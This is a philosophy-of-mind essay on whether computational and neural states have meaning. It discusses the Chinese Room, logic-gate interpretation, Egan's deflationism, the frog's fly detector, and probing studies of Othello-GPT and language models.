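Pylyshyn's case gives us good grounds for using content to explain what people do, since we can predict the witness's behaviour from what she believes and wants, even in circumstances that nobody has listed in advance. Jackson and Pettit show that someone can accept this without accepting the stronger claim that content itself causes her finger to move. Neither claim explains why her state is about the crash. Fodor's laws apply to her only if she already has a belief with the right content, and a program explanation also assumes that she has it. Dretske does offer an account of what gives a state its content, but someone could accept everything he said about how the rat's brain came to connect the tone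 with the lever and still deny that the rat's state is about the tone.

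## One program for a chess game and a war, and the Chinese Room

An engineer could, in principle, copy the wiring of the rat's brain and use the copy to sort letters. Each step inside the copy would match a step inside the rat, but it would be odd to say that the copy's states were about a tone. Fodor used a similar example about computers in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) traces the example to a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey. In it, one computer simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess. The two programs could be so alike that the machines go through the same inner states in the same order. Someone with a complete record of both machines' voltages could not then tell which one was simulating the war.

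In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett (1991) describes Fodor's target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics is roughly the view that a sentence means whatever procedure a computer carries out when processing it. Suppose the question "Is the bishop on the long diagonal?" makes the chess machine compare two numbers in its memory. In the war machine, "Is the tank on the coast road?" could trigger the same procedure, even though that question is about a tank rather than a bishop.

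A war doesn't have turns or sixty-four squares, so an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. Fodor only needed it to be possible, though, and some real cases come close. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, after a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. A program that plays the murder-mystery game Clue using a single general rule of logic could also prove theorems unrelated to the game. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecule and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He gave them a solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it in terms of chemistry. Rapaport leaves it open whether such cases involve one algorithm or two.

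### One gate, two functions

Suppose a single gate on a computer chip has two inputs and one output. It outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. To say which logical function the gate computes, we have to decide which voltage counts as 1 (true) and which as 0 (false).

| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
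| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the last column, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The voltages are the same in both.

Swapping 1 and 0 doesn't always change the function a circuit computes. A full adder is a circuit that adds three binary digits. If its inputs are 1, 1 and 0, its output is 10, which is two in binary. If we swap 1 and 0, the inputs are 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 01, which is one. The circuit adds correctly on both readings, but it adds different numbers.

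Rapaport discusses an example from Michael Rescorla, who doubts that computation ignores meaning. Two machines run the same short program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. Given the numerals "115" and "20", each prints "5". This is correct for the first machine, whose users write numbers in base 10. The second machine's users write in base 13, where "115" stands for 169 + 13 + 5 = 187 and "20" stands for 26, so the correct answer is 1. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 machine really executes the program for greatest common divisors. Someone who thinks that computation is purely formal would say that the machines do the same thing and their users differ.

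### Six ways to relabel three people

A similar argument works for a whole language. Suppose the language is about just three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, whose names in it are `a`, `b` and `c`. Its two predicates are `F`, which means "is left-handed", and `R`, which means "taught". Ann is the only left-hander. Ann taught Ben, Ben taught Cal, and nobody taught anyone else.

A relabelling replaces each person with one of the three, using each of them exactly once. We apply it to names and predicates alike. For example, if Ben replaces Ann, then the name that stood for Ann now stands for Ben, and the predicate that applied to Ann now applies to Ben. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing:

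| `a`, `b`, `c` stand for | `F` applies to | `R` relates |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | Ann | Ann to Ben, Ben to Cal |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | Ben | Ben to Ann, Ann to Cal |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | Cal | Cal to Ben, Ben to Ann |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | Ann | Ann to Cal, Cal to Ben |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | Ben | Ben to Cal, Cal to Ann |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | Cal | Cal to Ann, Ann to Ben |

The sentence `Fa` is true in every row, because `F` always applies to whoever `a` stands for. `Rab` is also true in every row, while `Fb` and `Rba` are false in every row. Every other sentence that consists of a predicate and names also has the same truth value in every row.

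All longer sentences keep their truth values too. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and", "or" or "if" depends only on the truth of its parts, which hasn't changed. Sentences with "someone" or "everyone" keep their truth values because a relabelling uses each person exactly once, and a person fits a description on the old reading exactly when that person's replacement fits it on the new one.

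The replacements could also be three towns, if we let `F` and `R` apply to the towns in the same pattern. This is how one set of symbols could be about chess pieces or about soldiers. Putnam and Quine both used arguments of this kind to question whether words have definite references.

So if we know only which formulas are true and which lead to which, we can't tell what they are about. For example, adding rules to the simple inference machine would not guarantee that the string `blick` is about rain if the rules only connected strings with one another and some other subject had the same pattern.

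A formula still can't mean just anything. `Rab` is true and `Rba` is false, so `R` can't mean "is the same height as". Facts missing from the list of true sentences may also single out one reading. If the machine had a camera and wrote `Fa` when it saw Ann but not when it saw Ben, that would be a reason to prefer some rows to others. Putnam would answer that if we add the sentence "`a` stands for whoever causes it", we can relabel the word "causes" as well. But that would relabel only a description of the camera's connection with Ann, not the connection itself, which isn't a sentence.

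### The Chinese Room

John Searle's best-known argument also starts from the idea that form doesn't determine meaning. In 1980 he imagined someone who knows only English alone in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters in an English rule book and follows its instructions to pass out other characters, which are sensible answers. The people outside think there is a Chinese speaker in the room, but the person inside doesn't understand any Chinese.

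According to *Searle's chinese room argument*, an entry in a field guide to the philosophy of mind, Searle relied on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. We can set out the main argument like this:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something to them.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough for meaning.
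4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is an argument for the third premise, because the person has everything a program could provide and still doesn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes the narrow conclusion that running a program isn't enough for a mind from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems at all and must result from biological processes. The four steps don't establish the broader conclusion, because even if the narrow one is true, a mind might consist of a program together with something else, such as the right connections with the world.

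The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders think the example makes us focus on the wrong agent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. The person is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper. We don't expect one part of a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese on its own, and perhaps the whole system understands it even if the person doesn't.

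Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room. He still wouldn't understand Chinese. Since everything in the system would then be in him, Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

This last step is doubtful. The man says no if we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, but if we ask in Chinese, he follows the rules and produces characters that mean yes. Searle takes the English answer to settle the matter. Defenders of the virtual mind reply say that running the program might produce a second mind that uses the man's brain but isn't the man. If so, we can't find out about it by asking him in English. This may sound far-fetched, but so does Searle's premise that the man could memorise a rule book for answering any question in Chinese.

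In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland pressed the worry about intuition with a parody. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have waved a magnet in a dark room, seen nothing, and concluded that electromagnetic forces are not enough for light. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too long and weak to see. The Churchlands thought Searle's room might likewise contain too little of the right thing for understanding to be obvious. Searle replied that light follows from the physical powers of electromagnetism, whereas symbols have no powers just because of their form.

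Rapaport once was in a position a little like that of the man in the room. He was about to teach students to use a spreadsheet but had never used one. His teaching assistant told him to put a number in one cell and a number in another, then type an equals sign in a third and click on the first two. He did so without knowing that he was adding. Most of us would probably say that he still added the numbers, so a person can complete a task by following steps without knowing what the task is. Searle could fairly reply that adding is different from understanding. Rapaport rejects Searle's argument for a different reason. He thinks a system can understand symbols by relating them to other symbols inside it, a view he calls syntactic semantics.

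The relabelling argument does not depend on intuitions about who understands what. We can check all six rows, and anyone who accepts the rules of logic has to accept the result. But the argument supports a weaker claim, which is not about understanding. It also applies to a fluent Chinese speaker as much as to a computer, because we could relabel a list of her inner sentences too. So it can't show that brains have something that computers lack. It supports Searle's third premise only if "manipulating symbols by their shape" excludes all connections between the symbols and the world. A working computer has some of these connections, which is why the robot reply gives the program cameras and limbs, and why people now speak of symbol grounding, the problem of connecting symbols with things.

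### Does syntax depend on an observer?

Searle later made the more radical claim that a computer's physics does not give it syntax. In the Chinese Room argument, he had assumed that computers have syntax and denied that this gives them meaning. Searle (2002) separates three questions. He says that the mind is not a program, and that a computer can simulate the brain, but only in the sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. The third question is whether the brain is a digital computer. He thinks this has no clear answer, because nothing is a digital computer in itself. Unlike a stone's mass, which doesn't depend on an observer, a voltage counts as a 1, or as a symbol at all, only because someone treats it as one.

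Searle's most striking example was the wall behind him. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. If a matching pattern is enough to run a program, then the wall is running WordStar.

Many philosophers replied that running a program takes more than containing a pattern that matches it. When someone presses K, a computer running WordStar puts a K on the screen, and if she had pressed L, it would have put an L there. A pattern that someone picks out in the wall afterwards has no such consequences. Similarly, nobody has to decide what the gate does when its inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts, because we can measure the output.

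The reply deals with the wall, but not entirely with Searle's worry. Even after we have measured everything, we may have a choice about which voltages to group as one symbol. Imagine a device with three levels of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in all other cases. If we count only high as 1, and group medium with low as 0, the device computes AND. If we group medium with high as 1, it computes OR. We are choosing where one symbol ends and another begins, rather than swapping the labels on two fixed symbols, and that seems to be a question about syntax.

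This still leaves much less freedom than Searle claimed. The device has two reasonable groupings, and its measured behaviour rules out most others. How the device is used may also favour one of the two, for example if a motor connected to the output responds only to high voltage.

Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, similarly argues that symbols depend on conventions and so can't explain how mental states come to have meaning. Unlike some critics, he thinks research in computational psychology can go on without Fodor's philosophical claims.

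### Does a computation need content?

The gate also matters to philosophers who don't share Searle's doubts about computers. Some of them hold a semantic view of computation, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, defends this view with two robot arms that contain the same gate. The output of his gate is high whenever at least one input is high. Each arm has a left sensor and a right sensor on its gripping surface:

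- In one arm, touching a sensor sends a high voltage to the gate, and high output moves the arm. The arm moves if an object touches either side.
- In the other arm, touching a sensor sends a low voltage, and low output moves the arm. The arm moves only if there is contact on both sides.

We would explain the first arm by saying that its gate computes OR, and the second by saying that its gate computes AND. But the gates are physically the same, so the difference must come from outside them. Shagrir's explanation is that high voltage represents contact in the first arm and low voltage represents contact in the second. He accepts that a computational theory does not mention contact or grippers, but he thinks that facts about them settle which function the system computes.

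Dietrich (1989) used a semantic view against Stich. He argued that computational psychology requires us to interpret inner states, so we can't give up interpretation and keep computational explanation. If he is right, Stich was wrong to see his uninterpreted formulas as a purified form of computational psychology, and giving up interpretation would force psychologists who study memory, perception and problem solving to change their methods completely. But a theory that states laws about uninterpreted formulas could still be true and useful, whether or not we call it computational.

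Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic view defines computation without reference to content. On this view, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the job of processing certain states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states. Unlike a wall, a calculator has this job, which is why a faulty one makes mistakes and doesn't just behave unusually. The gates in both arms follow the same rule about voltages, so on a strict version of the view they perform the same computation, and "AND" and "OR" are two names for it.

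According to Shagrir, Piccinini can also appeal to the gate's immediate causes and effects, such as the sensors and the motor. Shagrir objects that the ambiguity then returns for the arm as a whole. The first arm, for example, moves if there is contact on the left *or* the right. We can equally say that it stays still if there is no contact on the left *and* none on the right. With the same wiring, the arm computes OR if contact and movement count as 1, and AND if their absence counts as 1. Some other defenders of a mechanistic view therefore bring in facts about the environment.

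It isn't obvious that they need to. The table of voltages and the wiring are enough to predict when each arm will move, and both descriptions of the first arm give the same predictions. Shagrir can insist that only one of them correctly describes what the arm computes, but he would have to show that something depends on which one is correct.

### Egan's mathematical functions and everyday glosses

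Frances Egan thinks that a computational theory specifies which function a system computes, but not what its states are about in the everyday sense. *Interpretational Semantics* compares an adding machine to London's Tower Bridge, which helps explain the first half of this view. The lower span leads from button presses to the display they produce, and the upper span leads from two numbers to their sum. The towers connect the spans by pairing buttons and displays with numbers. The machine adds if going up one tower, across the top and down the other always leads to the display that the machine produces.

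Egan calls the numbers on the upper span mathematical content. Her example comes from Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of the visual system smooths the image and measures how sharply brightness changes. A simplified version leaves out the smoothing and works on a single row of points. For each point, it adds the brightness of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own brightness. If the brightness values are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the results for the four inner points are 0, 6, −6 and 0. The switch from positive to negative shows where the brightness jumps.

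We would naturally say that the system has found an edge. In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan calls this a gloss, meaning an informal description that serves the theorist's purposes. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sums up the book in three claims: there is no special relation of representing between a mental state and what it is about; the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none; and people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

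Besides Marr's function, algorithm and hardware, a full computational theory has what Egan calls an ecological component, made up of general facts about the system's normal surroundings. For example, sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the edges of objects. This fact explains why computing the function helps an animal to see, and Egan thinks we can state it without saying that anything represents an edge. The gloss is useful because it lets us sort the system's results into correct ones and mistakes. If a shadow produces the same switch from positive to negative, we say that the system has wrongly detected an edge, even though it does the same calculation as it would for a real one.

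This is a milder version of Fodor's two machines. If a mechanism in the ear computed the same function over sound as the one in the eye, Egan would say that the two had the same mathematical content, although nobody would describe the ear's mechanism as detecting edges. She wants theories to apply in surroundings where the usual gloss would make no sense. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that this assumes what Egan needs to prove, because it is an open question whether the states in the eye and the ear are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and Orlandi thinks that what a state represents likewise depends on what it is for in the system containing it.

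Egan also argues that everyday content is indeterminate. We could say that the visual system represents an edge or that it represents a break in the light, and she thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain. Orlandi answers that a state may represent something even if we can't say exactly what, and that some answers are clearly worse than others. This seems right, but Egan can agree, since she accepts that causal facts limit the choice and denies only that they settle it.

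Two critics, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, argue that neuroscientists can't identify the relevant signals in the brain without first assuming what those signals represent. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers look for activity that varies with something, such as a feature of a stimulus, but she regards that feature as a cause that helps determine content, not as the content itself. In her view, an assumption about content can guide a search without becoming part of the finished theory. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content does explain things in some areas of neuroscience.

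Shagrir's arms are harder for Egan, because she wants the choice between AND and OR to be part of the theory, not the gloss. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she says that the facts that matter are causal, and that specifying how the gate responds to different voltages settles everything about its computation. This convincingly explains why the arms move, but not why the gate computes OR in one arm and AND in the other, since it responds to voltages in the same way in both. If the wiring makes the difference, we still have the two descriptions of the first arm. Egan could say that both describe one causal pattern equally well, but then the choice of function begins to look like part of the gloss too. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that computational models are idealised, and recommends giving up realism about mathematical content as well.

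Egan compares reports of ordinary beliefs with measurements, much as Stich did with his formulas. We use the sentence "it is raining" to pick out a set of causes of Mary's behaviour, just as we use a number to pick out a room's temperature. On Egan's view, this doesn't commit us to an inner sentence that means it is raining. Everyday psychology is therefore compatible with Fodor's language of thought but doesn't require it.

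Orlandi finds the comparison helpful but incomplete. We can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is unclear what the corresponding choice would be for beliefs. We also have to distinguish Mary's belief that it is raining from her hope that it is. And Orlandi asks why the words "it is raining" pick out the causes of taking an umbrella rather than those of uncontrollable laughter. A realist can say that Mary has an inner state that represents rain. Egan could answer that rain usually causes the state, that the state usually leads Mary to take an umbrella, and that we don't need to add that it represents rain. The realist may reply that a state with these causes and effects, and perhaps the right history, already represents rain.

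## A frog's fly detector and a network trained on Othello: what could tie inner states to the world

Much of the debate about which causes, effects and history tie an inner state to the world has been about frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past, usually a fly. But if an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, certain cells in its visual system fire just as they do for a fly, and the frog swallows the pellet.

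The frog's cells fire in the same way for a fly and a pellet, and the firing has the same effect on the tongue. If we describe only what happens inside the frog, we have no reason to call one snap correct and the other a mistake. To justify saying, as we naturally would, that the firing means there is a fly and that the frog was mistaken about the pellet, we need some relation that the cells have to flies and not to pellets.

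### Cameras and dictionaries

One suggestion is to add sensors and limbs. Defenders of the robot reply to Searle accept that the program in the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but think it might if it controlled a robot that could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answered that we could put the man inside the robot. The robot's camera would send him more symbols, and some of the symbols he sent out would move its arms, but he wouldn't know this and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

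That may be right about the man, but it leaves open whether the symbols are about anything. If a certain symbol reaches him whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, that symbol is connected with hamburgers even if he doesn't know it, and no single cell in the frog understands anything about flies either.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad separated these questions in 1990. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that he asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something apart from anyone's interpretation of them, whether or not the machine understands them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary entirely in Chinese would only be led from one unfamiliar string to another. Harnad called the difficulty of getting out of this circle the symbol grounding problem.

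Unlike Searle, Harnad aimed his argument only at AI systems built from symbols and explicit rules, and he thought the problem could be solved. He proposed that neural networks could learn to sort sensory input into categories such as horses and stripes, which would give a few basic symbols their meaning. The system could then learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse" without having seen one.

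Sensors don't fully explain what inner states are about, though. The frog has eyes, but we still can't say why its cells are about flies rather than pellets.

### Causes and the problem of error

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both make the frog's cells fire, so the firing means "fly or pellet". The frog could then never be wrong, because anything that made the cells fire would be part of what the firing meant. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

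In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey the main theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each. One is Dretske's, which starts from the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. On his strict definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, a state carries the information that *p* only if the probability of *p*, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. A state therefore can't carry false information, so Dretske had to explain how it could still represent something false. His answer was that a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of a learning period. So a child who learns to recognise dogs when only dogs are around can later mistake a fox for a dog.

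But a fox would also have set off the child's state during the learning period, if one had turned up, so it is hard to say why the state didn't mean "dog or fox" all along. Appealing to a learning period also doesn't obviously help with the frog, which doesn't seem to need to learn to recognise flies.

In Fodor's theory, errors depend on correct cases. A mule painted with stripes can make me think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped having this effect, painted mules would stop too. The reverse doesn't hold, since I could learn to spot the paint and still recognise zebras. Fodor called this one-way dependence asymmetric, and he held that because of it, my thought is about zebras.

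We can try the same test on the frog. If we altered its cells so that they no longer responded to flies, they would also stop responding to pellets of the same size and speed. If we made them ignore those pellets, they would ignore flies too, unless we also gave the frog a new way to tell the two apart. Each response depends on the other, so on Fodor's theory the firing seems to be about small dark moving things, and the frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

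### What the frog's cells are for

Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, so even a diseased heart has the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics uses functions of this kind to explain content. Its best-known defenders, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, held that what a state is about depends on the function of the state or of the mechanism that uses it. This makes error much easier to explain, since something can have a function and fail to perform it.

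But it is not obvious what the frog's cells are for. They helped its ancestors catch flies by responding to small dark moving things, most of which were flies where those frogs lived. Frogs that detected flies would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring as frogs that detected small dark moving things, so the history of selection fits both descriptions of the cells' function.

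Millikan looked at the mechanisms that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when food was within reach, so the signal means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. Karen Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, she holds that the perceptual states of toads, which hunt in much the same way, have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects and therefore represent such objects. On her view, an animal that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly but was unlucky that it wasn't food.

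Papineau's theory works best for creatures with separate beliefs and desires, because it takes the content of a belief to be roughly the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desires it serves. He was willing to accept that for simpler animals there may be no fact about which of the two descriptions is right.

A physiologist who wants to know why the cells fire at pellets needs Neander's description, and a biologist who wants to know why frogs have such cells needs to mention food. If we can choose between the two descriptions only by our interests, the frog's state has a less definite content than the English sentence "there is a fly".

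### Maps

A structural theory compares an inner state to a map. The relations between the marks on a map of London match the relations between the places they stand for, and a map can misplace one station but still place the rest correctly. Something like this is probably true of the frog, which has to aim its tongue. Different cells fire depending on where the fly is, and neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places.

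The arrangement helps explain how the frog represents where something is, but not what is there. The same structure can also match many different subjects. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on Othello, a much simpler environment than a frog's. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

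The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6. White can play C6 only because the disc on D5 is now black, but a written record of the game would contain just "C5" at this point.

The network, Othello-GPT, received only such records. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict each move from the ones before it. They didn't give it the rules, or even tell it that C4 is next to C5. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. It had not just memorised the games, since the error rate on the test games was still 0.02% when they left out every training game that began with C5, about a quarter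 of all possible games.

To test whether Othello-GPT had learned anything about the board, Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity. The network has eight layers, and after each layer its activity for a given move is a list of 512 numbers. The probes use these numbers to predict whether a particular square is empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified 26% when applied to an untrained network.

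This isn't enough to show that the network uses the board. The list of moves determines the position of every disc, so a powerful enough probe could extract the moves from the network's activity and compute the board from them. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activity while it was running until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and then let the network finish its prediction.

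Take the position after Black plays C5, and suppose we edit the activity so that the probe reports a white disc on D5. If the network relies on this state, it should predict moves that would be legal on the altered board:

| Disc on D5 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black (the real position) | C4, C6, E6 |
| White (after the edit) | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

The altered position is impossible, because every opening move in Othello turns a disc over. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to possible positions and 1,000 that led to impossible ones. For each edit, they counted two kinds of error: moves the network predicted that were illegal on the edited board, and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors for possible positions and 0.06 for impossible ones, compared with the 2.68 and 2.59 expected if the edits had had no effect. This is strong evidence that the probes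 had found something the network uses.

### Mine and yours

The probes that worked in 2022 were small neural networks. Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the numbers, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that these probes had failed because researchers had trained them to predict the wrong property of each square.

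The network sorts discs mainly by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. A simple probe for "black" would have to match opposite patterns on alternate turns, which a single weighted sum can't do. When Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

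The discovery also made editing easier. Each probe corresponds to a direction, which is another list of 512 numbers. To turn a disc on D5 from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for "D5 is mine" to the network's activity at each layer. The average number of errors fell to 0.10, from 2.72 without the edit. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02 errors.

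These results show that we should interpret a failed probe cautiously. In 2022 it was reasonable to conclude that the network had no simple code for the board, but it had one for a slightly different description of the board.

### A model of the board or a collection of shortcuts?

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The order should be the opposite if the network first works out the board and then uses it to choose moves. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to find the moves without the whole board. But edits still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network hadn't stopped using the board.

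In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT had learned a bag of heuristics. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the network gets from the board to the moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. One such rule might apply only to C5, and only when D5 is "yours" and E5 is "mine". Even a rule this narrow relies on what is on D5 and E5. The proposal is about how the network uses the board, so it is compatible with the account in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to predict legal moves.

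Other kinds of network seem to learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by testing how such networks learn new tasks. They took networks that could already predict Othello moves and gave them many small extra tasks. In each task, they assigned every board position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network on a few examples, and tested it on other games. If the network uses the board position to learn the task, it should give the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for different positions.

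The transformer trained to predict Othello moves, the same kind of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 for treating the same position alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different positions, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen Othello before these tasks scored 0.708 and 0.843. So learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to rely on the board.

The Othello network tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained it to output the whole board, it often misplaced some discs but recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, since the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one.

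These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. A network may rely on different things when it predicts a move and when it learns an unrelated task from a few examples. The networks may also have been less accurate than the original Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues say in one place that the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time and in another that nearly 100% were legal.

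The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Vafa's group of a network trained on championship games. The network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

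Cao and colleagues found that even this network becomes less reliable as the game goes on. The probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. But when a list of moves contains an illegal one, probes of the network's activity can usually detect the error and identify whether the square was occupied, the move trapped no discs, or it was the other player's turn.

### What are the network's states about?

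The state that probes decode as "D5 is mine" may be about a square on a board or only about a list of moves. In one sense there was never a disc on D5, because the boards in the random games, like the blocks in Winograd's program, were not real objects. But the program that generated the games must have tracked the position to choose legal moves, so the lists carried information about something besides themselves.

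A causal theory of belief has to require more than carrying information, since the list of moves also carries complete information about the board, and nobody thinks the list has beliefs. The immediate cause of the network's state is a list of moves, just as the immediate cause of the frog's neural firing is a pattern of light. But a huge number of different lists produce the state "D5 is mine". They have in common that, under the rules of Othello, they leave a disc on D5 that belongs to the player about to move, which is a reason to describe the state in terms of the board.

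A sceptic can reply that this common property is still a property of lists, because the moves determine the board. The impossible positions count against this reply to some extent. No legal list of moves leads to the position in the second row of the table, yet the network's predictions fit such positions very well. The sceptic could say that the edited state falsely represents the earlier moves as having left D5 white. But the predictions follow the individual squares whether or not any list could have produced that combination, so it is simpler to talk about a board.

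In teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on the history that selected it, which for the network is its training. Natural selection preserved the frog's cells because they helped frogs to reproduce, but the cells aren't about reproduction, because they helped by tracking prey. Similarly, training strengthened the network's states because they helped it to predict moves, but the states aren't only about moves, because they helped by tracking squares.

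However, tracking squares helped the network predict moves only when it made a difference to which moves were legal. If two positions allow the same next moves, telling them apart improves the predictions less, and Vafa and colleagues found that the network tends to treat them alike. "D5 is mine" and "D5 is in a state that makes these moves legal" may fit the training equally well, so choosing between them is very similar to choosing between "fly" and "small dark moving thing".

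Training similar networks differently could also give their states different functions. Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected a prediction. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on experts' games, probably because experts try to win.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides a test for structural theories. The researchers trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the squares' names scrambled, so that "C5" might stand for a square on the other side of the board. At first the network's codes for the two versions looked unrelated. But when the researchers rotated one code to fit the other as closely as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Random codes reached only 0.68. This indicates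 that the network had learned the same structure for both versions.

This is good evidence that the network had learned more than patterns in the names. It doesn't show that the structure is about Othello, because anything with the same pattern of states and permitted moves would have produced the same structure. As with Fodor's chess and war computers, we have to look outside the network to say which subject it represents, in this case at where the lists came from.

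### From board games to language

Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as their main example and extend the argument to language models. They list five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: an inner state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, share a structure with what it represents, and have its role because of some process of selection. They think language models satisfy all five.

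Some of the evidence is only about language. After "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple", and an experimenter can change the model's internal code for plurals to see whether that order reverses. A reversal would show that the code affects the output, but it wouldn't tie the code to anything outside the text, because whether a word is plural is a fact about the text.

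Researchers have also used simple probes to read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2, a model that learned only from text. In another experiment, GPT-3 was given examples that paired the names of reddish colours with the numerical codes computer screens use to display them, and it could then give suitable codes for blues. It had apparently learned how colours relate to one another, and the examples helped it connect those relations to the codes.

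The model probably learns geography partly from which words occur near one another, since writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. A sceptic may say that these word patterns are all it has learned. But its states could still be about places, just as the frog's cells could be about prey even though they respond to patterns of light.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar reply to the objection that a text-only model has no causal contact with cats. They say the model is connected to cats through the people who wrote the text it learned from, just as a model that learned about baseball from text is connected to baseball. They add that a state can represent something that doesn't cause it, as a barometer's reading represents a coming storm.

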